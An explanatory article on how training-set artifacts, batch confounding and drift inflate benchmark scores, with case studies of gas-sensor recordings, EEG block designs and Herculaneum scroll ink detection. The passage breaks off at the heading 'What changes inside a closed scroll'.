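# Training-data artifacts and distribution shift: why deep-learning models that score well on a benchmark can fail on production data

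## How a training set's artifacts can raise a test score and fail in use

In deep learning, a computer adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers, until the function's outputs fit a large collection of examples called the training set. For a classifier, each example pairs an input (a photograph, a sound clip, the readings of a chemical sensor) with a label such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Developers then score the finished model on other examples. When many groups score their models on the same examples in the same way, they have a benchmark. Some models do very well on a benchmark but badly when a hospital or factory uses them.

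Artifacts in the training data are a common cause of failure in production. An artifact is a feature that comes from how people collected, prepared, stored or recorded the examples, rather than from what the model should predict. Examples include the tint of one laboratory's dye and the traces that a file format's compression leaves in a recording. Production data, which a model receives in actual use from the population it is meant to serve, may lack the artifact or have it in other places. Any difference between training and production in the joint distribution of inputs and labels (which inputs occur, which labels occur, and how the two go together) is a distribution shift.

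Whether developers notice the problem before release depends on how they test the model. In an internal test, they hold back part of the collection, usually at random, and score the model on that part. In an external test, they score it on examples collected at another site, at another time or with other equipment. An external test comes closer to production conditions but does not fully reproduce them. For example, a second hospital's archive of clean, carefully labelled scans may resemble the first hospital's archive more than it resembles the scans either hospital produces in routine work.

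### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Positives are the cases a model should flag, and negatives are the rest. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the model flags, and specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. It is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of positives and negatives in the data, so it nearly equals specificity when positives are rare.

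Most classifiers give each input a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which a score counts as a positive finding. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC can mislead because it measures only ranking. If a new camera raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but specificity at the old threshold would fall.

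### Three faults that a random split cannot expose

A model that passes its internal test may fail in use because it relied on a shortcut, because the real signal now looks different, or because of how people selected the examples. These causes need different fixes, so it helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a clinic places a ruler beside a mole before photographing it, but only when the doctor already finds the mole suspicious. A network can then score well on the clinic's photographs by detecting rulers. This kind of decision rule is called a shortcut. It works on the training set because an artifact correlates with the label there, and it fails on data without that correlation. Removing the rulers, or adding them to photographs of harmless moles, would prevent the network from using this shortcut.

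A model can also learn the feature its developers intended and still fail when physical conditions change. For example, engineers might train a crack detector on photographs of dry concrete, where a crack is a dark line on pale grey. Wet concrete darkens to nearly the shade of the crack, so the detector would miss cracks that it would find on a dry surface. Removing artifacts from the training set would not help, because the detector learned from the cracks themselves rather than from an artifact that appeared alongside them. The engineers need photographs of wet concrete, or a way to make the dry ones look wet.

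Selection is harder to see, because each example can be correct on its own. Suppose half the people with a disease and half the people without it wear glasses, so that glasses carry no information about the disease. A research team recruits most of its positives through an eye clinic and most of its negatives through a sports club. In the resulting sample, 90% of the positives wear glasses, compared with 10% of the negatives. Every photograph and diagnosis is correct, but the link between glasses and disease exists only in the sample. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) call such links sampling-induced and trace all of them, at a high level, to selection bias. World-induced links, by contrast, also hold in reality, but the developers do not want the model to use them. The paper's running example is a classifier that should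 tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds really do appear more often against water, so that link is world-induced. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that link would be sampling-induced.

These faults can occur in the same dataset, and a model can exploit a correlation created by how the data were selected just as it exploits a ruler. The remedy differs, because cropping can remove a ruler from a picture but not a patient's age. In many tasks, age also carries real information that the model should use.

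### A worked example

The shortcut has a simple formal statement. Let *a* be 1 when the artifact is present and 0 when it is absent, and let *y* be the label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The trouble arises when

P_train(*y* | *a*) ≠ P_production(*y* | *a*),

that is, when the artifact predicts the label differently in the two settings. A random split gives every example the same chance of landing in the test set, whatever its *a* and whatever its *y*. So, apart from sampling noise, P_test(*y* | *a*) equals P_train(*y* | *a*). The split copies the training relation into the test. A bigger test set does not help; it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

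Suppose a collection holds 500 positives and 500 negatives, and the artifact appears in 450 of the positives and 50 of the negatives. A model that uses only the artifact predicts "positive" whenever it is present. On a random fifth of the collection, with about 100 examples of each class, the model flags about 90 of the positives and 10 of the negatives. Its sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all about 90%, and its AUC is about 0.90, even though it has learned nothing about the disease.

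Two kinds of production data show this. In the first, the artifact appears in half of each class, as it would if every clinic used rulers half the time, regardless of whether the case was positive. In the second, the artifact never appears, and only 2% of cases are positive.

| Data | Artifact on positives | Artifact on negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
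| Random split | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Production, artifact unrelated to label | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Production, artifact absent, 2% positive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, 200 out of 10,000 people have the disease and the model finds none of them. It is right about the other 9,800, so its accuracy is 98%, higher than the 90% it scored in the internal test. Anyone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the model had improved after release.

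Real networks seldom rely on an artifact alone. They combine it with real signal, and how much performance they lose in production depends on the mixture. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) includes a small speech experiment of this kind. The researchers took IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech recorded in five sessions, and added a cough at a random point in every clip labelled "happy" and in no others. They trained a model on four sessions and tested it on the fifth. The AUC for "happy" was 0.761 on the untouched clips and 0.943 with the coughs. Holding out a whole session is stricter than splitting clips at random, but the score still rose because the coughs followed the label in that session too.

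### Shortcut learning and its other names

The general idea is now called shortcut learning, largely because of *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions such as real use. The paper argues that most possible rules do not fit even the training set, and that some overfit it and fail on new examples from the same source. The rules that also work on those examples include both shortcuts and the rules the developers intended, and only data that differ systematically from the training set can separate them.

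Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout. A plain three-layer network learned position, so it fell to random guessing when the researchers removed the link between position and category. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned this particular shortcut, so architecture matters as well as data. People decide that shape is the right rule, because nothing in the training pictures marks it as such.

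Other communities use other terms for much the same thing. The "Clever Hans effect" is named after a horse that seemed to understand its questioners' language but was reacting to their faces; it could not answer when it could not see them. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech datasets, uses the term for strong performance that rests on unintended or task-irrelevant features that correlate with the label. A "spurious correlation" is the link in the data, whether or not a model uses it. "Simplicity bias" is networks' tendency to prefer easily fitted features, which partly explains why they learn artifacts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the field as "terminologically fractured", with each group citing mostly its own work. They also point out that validation data, which developers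 use to choose between versions of a model, often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set. In that case, the shortcut inflates the model's score and also influences which version developers release.

"Confounder" is the term most likely to confuse readers because it is used in several ways. In the broad sense, it is a variable linked to both the input and the label, which a model can use to predict the label. The hospital is a confounder in this sense if one hospital uses a different scanner from the others and also has more of the sick patients. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses the term as a synonym for the spurious feature itself. Steinmann and colleagues would reserve it for its meaning in causal inference, a common cause that makes two things correlate.

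Geirhos and colleagues doubted in 2020 that larger datasets would stop models from relying on training-set artifacts. The 2025 paper on counterexamples concludes that neither scale nor self-supervised training, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, inherently solves the problem.

### How far a confounded batch can bias an internal test

The worked example assumes a model that uses only the artifact. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* (Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi, 2014) examines whether ordinary methods, applied with ordinary care, come close to this on gene-expression data. These data record how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample. The readings vary with the technician, the reagents and even the time of day, so samples that a laboratory processes together, called a batch, share incidental properties.

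Researchers drew random samples from real measurements in PETACC-3, a colon cancer trial, and assigned them to two equal groups, as if to "treated" and "control". In the null version of the experiment, no gene truly differed between the groups, so a classifier relying on real group differences could do no better than chance. They then simulated processing in two batches by shifting many genes in one batch relative to the other, and varied how closely batch matched group. They used four levels, ranging from equal shares of both groups in each batch to a complete match, with all of one group in one batch and all of the other group in the second.

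They trained four standard classifiers on these data (random forests, support vector machines, nearest neighbours and penalised logistic regression), with ten simulated datasets for every setting. The internal test was nested cross-validation, which is careful practice. Cross-validation splits the data into parts, tests on each part after training on the rest, and averages the results. The nested form also picks the genes and tunes the settings inside each training portion, so that no information leaks from the held-out part. The external test used separate, balanced samples without a batch effect.

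In the null version, there was no real difference between the groups, so the external error necessarily stayed close to 50% at every level of confounding. The cross-validated error was also close to 50% when batch and group were unrelated, but it fell as the two became more closely aligned and reached 0 at full confounding.

The internal estimate was less biased when some genes really did differ between the groups. Soneson and colleagues saw no discernible bias in it at the two lower levels of confounding. At the higher levels, the classifiers selected more and more genes that were related only to the batch, and the internal score diverged from the external one. A Wilcoxon test, which assesses each gene separately, selected more batch-related genes than the lasso, which considers all the genes together.

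Soneson and colleagues tried removing the batch effect before building classifiers. They used ComBat, a common method that estimates each gene's average and spread within each batch and adjusts the readings to match. This produced better classifiers when there was real signal and mild confounding, but it failed under heavier confounding, for a reason that has little to do with ComBat in particular. To preserve real differences between the groups, the analyst specifies each sample's group. Where batch and group overlap, this also preserves part of the batch effect. When they coincide completely, no separate group difference remains to preserve, so the method equalises the two batches. A gene that happens to be higher in one group in the training part must then be lower in that group in the held-out part, which makes the cross-validated error far too high. After correction, an internal test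 can therefore underestimate or overestimate the error.

None of the four classifiers is a deep network, but all four behaved alike. At full confounding, nothing in the training data distinguishes a batch difference from a group difference, so a more powerful model would have no more information for separating them. *Empirical evaluation of data normalization methods for molecular classification* reports consistent results from later simulations that used real microarray measurements of one set of samples. When handling effects were confounded with the class, three common normalisation methods tended to improve accuracy on independent data, but cross-validation still gave a biased estimate of that accuracy.

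The problem also occurs outside simulations. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* reports on a blood test that classifies women by the RNA in their platelets. The researchers found a clear batch effect tied to the hospital of origin and could not correct it without losing performance. They then collected new samples at a single centre from 37 patients and 36 age-matched controls, using the same protocol, and classified them blind. The two classifiers had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54. Because the sample was small, the confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.4 to 0.7, and both include 0.5, the value expected by chance. Training on batch-corrected data raised the AUC to only about 0.63. Results like this are why *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* advises testing on new batches instead of merging all the batches and splitting them into training and test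 sets.

### When only the prevalence changes

A model's score can drop in use even if the model did not rely on an artifact, because the proportion of positive cases can change. Benchmarks often hold equal numbers of positives and negatives, while in a screening programme perhaps one person in fifty has the disease. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) notes that this kind of change gets little attention compared with new architectures and training methods, though it can occur when nothing else about the data changes.

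If the artifact still appears on 90% of positives and 10% of negatives in production, but positives are now only 2% of cases, the model that reads only the artifact will flag 180 of the 200 positives and 980 of the 9,800 negatives among 10,000 people. Its sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, and its AUC is still 0.90. But only 180 of the 1,160 people it flags, about 16%, have the disease, compared with 90% in the balanced test set.

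When class prevalence changes, P(*y* | *a*) can change a great deal even if the artifact appears in each class as often as before. A difference in P(*y* | *a*) between training and production therefore doesn't prove that a shortcut has broken. To check for that, developers can compare P(*a* | *y*), how often the artifact appears within each class. A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect P(*a* | *y*), and developers can correct for it by recalculating the reported probabilities or moving the threshold. If P(*a* | *y*) has moved to 50% in both classes, no threshold will help, because the scores no longer rank positives above negatives.

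## Ageing gas sensors and brain recordings made in blocks

Many instruments drift, meaning their readings change slowly even when the thing they measure stays the same. If researchers record all of one class before starting the next, a model can use the drift to estimate when a recording was made and infer the class from that. Switching often between classes avoids this problem because every class then contains early and late readings, so the time of a recording doesn't reveal its class.

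Suppose that the reading at time *t* is

*x*(*t*) = *s*(*y*) + *d*(*t*) + noise,

where *y* is the class, *s*(*y*) is the instrument's response to it and *d*(*t*) is the drift. When each class fills a single stretch of time, *t* determines *y*. A model that can roughly recover *t* from *d*(*t*) doesn't need *s*(*y*) at all. A random split makes this easy, because it scatters the test examples among training examples from shortly before and after, nearly all of which have the same label. This is the full confounding of batch with group that Soneson and colleagues simulated, with stretches of time as the batches. It has turned up in a popular set of gas-sensor recordings and in a much-disputed set of brain recordings.

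### Why metal-oxide gas sensors drift

A metal-oxide gas sensor has a heated sensing layer whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface. The sensors are small and cheap, but each one responds to many gases, so engineers combine several types in an array and train a classifier on the pattern of readings.

In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) attribute most of the drift to ageing and poisoning. A sensor ages as its surface slowly reorganises. Poisoning happens when gases from earlier measurements, or other contaminants, bind to the surface and come off slowly or not at all. Changes in temperature, humidity and air pressure also shift the readings. A sensor's reading for clean air may therefore differ between spring and autumn, depending partly on which gases it was exposed to in between.

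### The wind-tunnel recordings

In 2013 Vergara and colleagues published recordings from 72 metal-oxide sensors, mounted on nine boards in a wind tunnel 2.5 metres long. Over 16 months they released ten gases, including ammonia, methane and carbon monoxide. They recorded every combination of gas, three wind speeds, five operating voltages and six sensor distances 20 times, which makes 18,000 recordings. Each recording lasts 260 seconds, with gas flowing from second 20 to second 200. Before and after each recording, they ventilated the tunnel at full speed for two minutes to return the sensors to their baseline, the reading they give without the test gas.

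By 2021 the dataset had more than 100 citations, and at least 17 publications had used it as a benchmark for gas classification. The original paper described the measurements as made "in a random order", which a reader could easily take to include the order of the gases.

Dennler and colleagues used the recording time in each file name to plot when each gas went through the tunnel. (One of them, Jordi Fonollosa, had also worked on the original dataset.) The gases came in separate batches, often several weeks apart and rarely overlapping. The experimenters had never alternated gases from one trial to the next, and had also worked through the distances, wind speeds and sensor temperatures in sequence.

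The sensors' baselines had shifted considerably over the same months, with jumps between recording sessions and slower changes within some of them. Because each gas was recorded on its own dates, the baseline was often correlated with the gas.

### Recognising a gas before its release

This suggested testing whether a classifier could identify the gas before there was any gas to detect. The researchers took the trials from one board at one wind speed and voltage and cut them into 100-millisecond windows. For each window, they trained a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries, on a random 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest. They repeated this ten times. Guessing among ten gases would be right about 10% of the time.

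The classifier was right 94.3% of the time in the first window, although the gas did not start flowing until 20 seconds later. Its accuracy reached 100% from second 40, when the sensors were presumably in the densest part of the plume.

We can't tell from this test what any published model relied on, because the sensors respond to gas once it arrives and a model could have learned that response. But a classifier can score so close to perfect using drift alone that a perfect score is no evidence that a model recognises gas. Since a linear classifier was enough, the problem comes from the recordings and isn't specific to deep learning.

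The baselines of these sensors drift, so engineers' standard correction is to subtract each trial's starting value. Dennler and colleagues subtracted the average of the first 100 milliseconds. Within one trial, drift is roughly a level plus a slope, *a* + *bt*, where *t* is now counted from the start of the trial. Subtracting the starting value removes *a* and leaves *bt*. If the slope also differs between recording periods, the clue should be absent at the start of the trial and grow over time.

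The results fit this account. Accuracy was at chance in the first window, clearly above chance by second 5 and about 80% by second 35, then jumped to nearly 100% at second 40. The accuracy at second 5 is the clearest evidence, because the gas was still shut off. By second 35 the gas had been flowing for 15 seconds, and Dennler and colleagues assume that it reached the sensors between seconds 30 and 40, so some of the 80% may be due to the gas.

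### Three gases recorded close together

Dennler and colleagues also looked for a part of the dataset that researchers could still use. They kept only methanol, ethylene and butanol, which had gone through the tunnel within a short period, so drift had less time to create differences between their recordings. They also dropped the sensor type that drifted most and switched to a board with less drift.

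On the raw readings, the classifier was right about 75% of the time before the gas release and hardly more often after it. With the starting value subtracted, accuracy stayed just above the chance level of 33.3% until the release, then climbed slowly to a little over 60%. A sound benchmark should produce this second pattern, because there is nothing to detect before the release.

The 60% score is not directly comparable with the scores near 100%, because the chosen board sits to one side of the plume, where less gas reaches it. Drift was strongest near the centre line, where the gas was most concentrated, which suggests that exposure to gas is a cause of the drift. If so, choosing a board with little drift also means choosing one with a weaker signal. Still, the classifier did far worse even though it had only three gases to tell apart instead of ten.

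Dennler and colleagues conclude that earlier studies very likely overestimated their accuracy, and urge the researchers behind the 17 publications to re-evaluate their results. Two of those publications had already reported unusually high accuracy on this dataset compared with others. Dennler and colleagues also suggest that a good method tested on cleaner data would have looked poor beside the inflated scores, and that its developers may have given it up.

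The recordings remain useful for questions that don't involve identifying the gas. Several groups have used metal-oxide sensors to estimate the distance to a gas source from fluctuations in the plume, and the audit's objection does not apply to that work.

### When drift lowers the score

Drift can also make a working classifier fail. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (Schaller, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) studies this using a different dataset, which Vergara and colleagues built for drift research. It holds 13,910 recordings of six gases by 16 sensors in a small test chamber. The recordings span 36 months, with a deliberate five-month gap that let the sensors become contaminated.

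Schaller and colleagues group the recordings into batches by date, train on the early batches and test on the later ones. They criticise the usual cross-validation and random sampling because these put examples from every stage of the drift in both the training and test sets. A model in use has no training examples from its own future. In the notation above, the response *s*(*y*) itself changes with time, so a classifier that learned a gas's early signature may not recognise the late one. This is the failure from the first section in which the real signal takes a new physical form.

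Splitting the data by date works only if each gas appears both early and late. If the experimenters recorded a gas in only one period, it would be missing from either the training set or the test set.

### Forty kinds of picture in forty blocks

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. These recordings also drift, because the skin's electrical potential and the wearer's state of mind change slowly.

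In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues reported that a network could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier result they cited was 29%, on 12 classes. Several follow-up papers used the same recordings, some to generate pictures of what people had supposedly seen.

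Six volunteers each looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 per class, for half a second apiece. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in a single 25-second block, followed by 10 seconds of black screen before the next class. The researchers pooled the six people's recordings and put 80% of the photographs in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 10% in the test set. On average, 40 of the 50 trials in a block went into training and five into testing, so a network could classify the test trials by recognising which block they came from.

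### What the re-analysis tested

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) at Purdue University suspected that the network was doing this. In *Training on the test set?*, they re-analysed the published data and made new recordings. When they ran the released code on the published data, the original network scored about 93%, higher than the published figure.

They first cut each classifier's input from nearly half a second of signal to a single one-millisecond sample, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen. The original network still scored 92.9%. A support vector machine scored 90.3%, a simple layered network 92.1% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 43.3%. Recognising an object takes the brain hundreds of milliseconds, so a single sample can show each electrode's signal level but not how the activity unfolds. The classifiers must therefore have been using something fairly steady.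 In principle, that could still have been a state of mind that went with the class, such as thinking about dogs throughout the dog block.

The new recordings addressed that possibility. One volunteer saw the same 2,000 photographs twice, once in blocks by class and once in random order. Two of the five classifiers reached 100% accuracy on the block recordings, but all five performed at chance on the random-order recordings.

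Li and colleagues then gave the random-order recordings false labels. They divided the session into 40 blocks of 50 trials and assigned each block its own class, although the photographs in it were a random mixture. A classifier could therefore predict the labels from the time of recording but not from the pictures. The support vector machine scored 100%, nearest neighbours 99.8%, a convolutional network 95.4% and the original network 76.7%. This test is the paper's most direct evidence that time alone can produce scores like the published one. It does not show how much of the published score came from time, because it used Purdue's recordings rather than the original ones.

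In the original recordings, each person saw each class in only one block, so keeping that block out of training also removes the person's only examples of the class. Li and colleagues therefore had to hold out a whole person, train on the other five and repeat this for all six. Accuracy on the full signal fell to between 2.7% and 3.4%, about chance. They attributed the drop to separating the blocks, but the test also changed the person. EEG differs a great deal between people, so a network that had learned how five people's brains respond to pictures of dogs might still fail on a sixth person.

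The last check was a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes from a signal. The 2017 paper described a filter that kept only activity between 14 and 71 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), but its authors told Li and colleagues by email that this was a misprint and they had not applied the filter. When Li and colleagues filtered the original data, the original network's accuracy fell from 93% to 32.4% with a cut-off of 14 Hz, and to just under 30% with cut-offs of 10 and 5 Hz, so most of the score had depended on slow drift. The remaining 30% is still 12 times chance, and it could come from the pictures or from some faster trace of the block. Filtering does not rule out such a trace, because Li and colleagues' convolutional network still scored 47.7% on their own false-label recordings after similar filtering.

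### The original group's reply

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues conceded that drift in the unfiltered data had inflated the 2017 result. But they reported that with proper filtering, accuracy on the original recordings was still about 50%, far above chance, and they argued that time contributed very little to it.

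The 50% comes from a newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, which scored 48.8% on activity between 55 and 95 Hz. The 2017 network scored 21.8% on the same band. Palazzo and colleagues argued that such fast activity is unlikely to carry a slow drift, and supported this with two tests.

The first used the black screens between blocks. If the recordings changed slowly and smoothly, the signal during a black screen should resemble the blocks on either side of it. They gave these stretches to networks trained on the picture blocks and counted an answer as correct if it matched either neighbouring class. The networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%, where chance was 5%. This is evidence against a smooth drift in the filtered data, but weaker evidence against a trace that starts and stops with the block. Networks that were not trained on blank-screen signals may also respond to them unpredictably.

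In the other test, they repeated the false-label experiment with six volunteers. The networks scored at most 9 percentage points above chance, which is the basis for their statement that time inflates accuracy by less than 10%. That figure applies to filtered data, the frequency bands they chose and networks trained on all six people together. When they instead used Purdue's filter settings and trained on one person at a time, as Li and colleagues had done, Purdue's convolutional network scored 17 points above chance.

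The reply compares the two groups' results with the 14–70 Hz filter. The Purdue figures come from a later version of that group's paper, with six volunteers. The Catania figures come from the original group, most of whom work at the University of Catania. Chance accuracy is 2.5%.

| Recordings | Training | Network | Real classes, in blocks | False block labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | One person at a time | Purdue's convolutional network | 53.4% | 53.3% |
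| Catania | One person at a time | Purdue's convolutional network | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Catania | Six people pooled | Purdue's convolutional network | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Catania | Six people pooled | EEG-ChannelNet | 40.5% | 15.8% |

In the Purdue recordings, false labels scored as well as real classes, so a brain response to the pictures isn't needed to explain the accuracy. In the Catania recordings, real classes scored 11 to 25 points higher than false labels, and Palazzo and colleagues attribute this gap to the brain's response to the pictures. The gap is their best evidence, but the real-class and false-label scores come from different recordings. The false-label volunteers had a single session, while the original volunteers had four sessions with ten classes in each, so anything that changed between those sessions would also have narrowed down the class. Even in the Catania recordings,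 false labels scored roughly six to eight times chance with these settings.

Palazzo and colleagues blamed the higher Purdue figures on the length of the sessions. Purdue's volunteers watched for more than 23 minutes with no reported break, compared with about 4 minutes per session in the original study. They argued that bored people stop attending to the pictures, leaving mostly drift in the signal. They showed that the effect of time grew with duration across four experiments: 4 points above chance at 4 minutes, 17 at 11 minutes, 50 at 23 minutes and 62 at 28 minutes. However, the experiments differed in more than duration, since the two longest were both from Purdue and the shortest was the black-screen test.

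Palazzo and colleagues also objected to random order as a test of whether EEG reveals the class of a picture. Their own random-order recordings gave chance accuracy with the true labels, so the two groups agree on the result, but they think random order hides a signal that blocks would bring out. They argue that when unrelated pictures follow each other every half second, the response to one runs into the next, and people don't settle on a category as they do when they see 50 dogs in a row.

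### Forty thousand pictures and ten watermelons

The Purdue group's next experiment answered part of this objection. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues recorded one man looking at 40,000 photographs in random order, 1,000 from each of 40 classes. Each photograph appeared for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank, so responses had more time to die away. In each of the 100 runs, the averaged signal showed a clear response when a picture appeared, so he was evidently looking.

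A support vector machine reached 5.0% accuracy and a convolutional network 5.1%. Chance was 2.5%, and with this many trials the difference is statistically significant. The 2017 network scored 2.2%. So EEG contains some information about the class, but the classifiers in this experiment could extract very little of it, and they needed at least half of this very large dataset to do so. The recordings came from one person, and each run lasted 20 minutes, well beyond the eight-minute limit that Palazzo and colleagues recommend.

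The Purdue group then argued in *Confounds in the Data* that a newer model, EEG-ChannelNet, did not remedy the confound in the recordings it used. In *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023) repeated the analysis on a large dataset without the confound, averaging the EEG over random samples from each class. Some methods did better than chance, but the one from Palazzo's group did not. Palazzo's group replied in *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning''* (2024), calling this evaluation "ineffective and unfair" and saying that the criticisms had no grounding in the cognitive neuroscience literature. The case against recording each class in a single block doesn't depend on this exchange, which is about whether one particular model can read EEG.

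A separate group made that case much stronger by using recordings that contained no brain activity. In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put EEG caps on ten watermelons and recorded each one for more than an hour. They cut the recordings into 40 blocks of 50 half-second samples, with 10-second gaps between blocks, and labelled the blocks as if they came from the 2017 experiment. A small convolutional network predicted the assigned class 88.8% of the time. With the same false labels on recordings of people listening to speech, it scored 69.8%.

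Xu and colleagues also trained the network on 34 of the 40 classes and tested it on the other six, so it could not answer correctly. When they chose the six at random, the network assigned 79% of the watermelon samples to a class recorded just before or after the true one. They also trained an image generator on the signals. In 27% of cases, its picture matched the category paired with the signal, out of 50 options, compared with 2% by chance.

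The effect also appears in recordings from a watermelon, so it does not depend on viewers losing interest in the pictures. Xu and colleagues found high accuracy in every frequency band they tried, which weakens the argument that fast activity is safe. They add that the strength of fast rhythms in living brains changes slowly, and that a filter that removed this change would also remove the response to the pictures. However, their 40 blocks came from continuous recordings, so they don't show how large the effect would be in four short sessions with breaks.

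Both groups accept that the 82.9% was inflated. The experiments with false labels and watermelons show that a network can score very highly on a block design without using any information from the pictures. It is still unclear how much of the 50% obtained after filtering comes from time. More analysis of the same recordings is unlikely to settle this, because each person saw each class in only one block.

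### Splitting by block, and recording so that a split can work

If each class appears in several blocks, researchers can keep every block entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Xu and colleagues split their data this way using EEG recordings from watermelons, relabelled to match two other kinds of EEG study. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 24.7% in a four-way emotion task, where chance is 25%, and from 82.7% to 50.0% in a two-way task about which speaker a listener is attending to, where chance is 50%.

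Another group recorded the same person in two sessions, to train on one and test on the other, but showed the classes in the same order both times. Ahmed and colleagues report that this design also inflates accuracy, though less than a split within one session, and that accuracy falls to chance when the order differs between sessions. They write that the EEG signal "encodes a clock", which restarts with each session.

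The best protection is to mix the classes during recording. For gas sensors, Dennler and colleagues recommend a pseudo-random order of gases and of every other setting, with frequent measurements of a reference gas to track the drift. If switching gases that often is impractical, experimenters can record several batches of each gas at different times, so the data can later be split by batch. They should also publish raw data and exact recording times, because the audit would have been much harder without the times in Vergara and colleagues' file names.

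EEG researchers have adopted these precautions unevenly. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024), a benchmark of responses to images, uses the first 30 images of each category for training and the last 20 for testing, to reduce the effect of time. This separates most training and test trials by more time than a random split does. But if all 50 images of a category are shown in one block, the last 20 are still closer in time to the first 30 than to almost all trials from other categories.

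The problem also persists outside picture studies. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a dataset in which people wrote all the repetitions of one letter during the same part of the session. The classifier mostly confused letters that are neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not only letters written with similar hand movements. If people wrote the letters in alphabetical order, those neighbours were also close together in time. Checking which classes a model confuses is easy, and it needs no timestamps if the recording order is known.

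Even when images are shown in random order, scores can be inflated if a model is tested on responses to images that were also in its training set. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined a dataset in which each person saw the same 72 images 72 times. At least 18 papers had tested their models this way, and Kilgallen and colleagues estimate that this overstated accuracy by about 4 to 7%. Some recent work avoids the overlap by testing on kinds of object that were absent from training. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026), which also cites the block-design problem, is one example.

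## Reading carbonised scrolls with models trained on broken fragments

In the gas-sensor and EEG recordings, a model could score well without detecting what it was meant to detect. The models used to read the Herculaneum scrolls did learn to detect real ink, but they learned from broken fragments, and ink inside a closed scroll looks different in an X-ray scan.

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonised a library of papyrus scrolls in a villa at Herculaneum. Excavators found the scrolls in the eighteenth century, and many fell to pieces when people tried to unroll them. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) counts 659 inventory numbers for unopened material, including 179 scrolls that may be complete or nearly so. To read one without opening it, researchers scan it with X-rays, trace the rolled sheet through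 the three-dimensional scan and flatten it by computer. A neural network then marks where it detects ink.

### Why only fragments had labels

The ink is soot and the papyrus is charred plant, so both are mostly carbon and absorb X-rays almost equally. People usually see no writing in a flattened scan, so they can't label the ink to train a network. Infrared photographs show the ink clearly, but only where the writing is exposed, because infrared light doesn't pass through papyrus. In practice, that meant using fragments that had broken off when people tried to open scrolls.

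In *EduceLab-Scrolls*, Parsons, Parker and colleagues (2023) aligned infrared photographs of broken scroll fragments with X-ray scans of the same pieces. They marked the ink in the photographs, which gave a label for each point on the scanned surface. Their network takes a small block of the scan and predicts whether there is ink at its centre. It has no information about the Greek alphabet, so any letters in its output come from many separate predictions placed side by side.

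They tested the method on four fragments, dividing each surface into a top and a bottom half. Eight networks each trained on seven halves and predicted the eighth. Precision *p*, the share of marked pixels that really were ink, was 0.58. Recall *r*, the share of ink pixels that the networks marked, was 0.41. The researchers combined the two as

F0.5 = 1.25*pr* / (0.25*p* + *r*),

which gives precision more weight than recall, because a false stroke can mislead a reader more than a missing one. The result was 0.53. A papyrologist (a scholar of texts on papyrus) who didn't know the fragments then transcribed the networks' output, and recovered 42% of the 125 letters that were legible in the infrared photographs.

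In this internal test, a network predicted the top half of a fragment after training on the bottom half, which came from the same sheet and scan and had the same ink. Its scores were therefore little evidence of how well it would read a closed scroll.

### What changes inside a closed scroll

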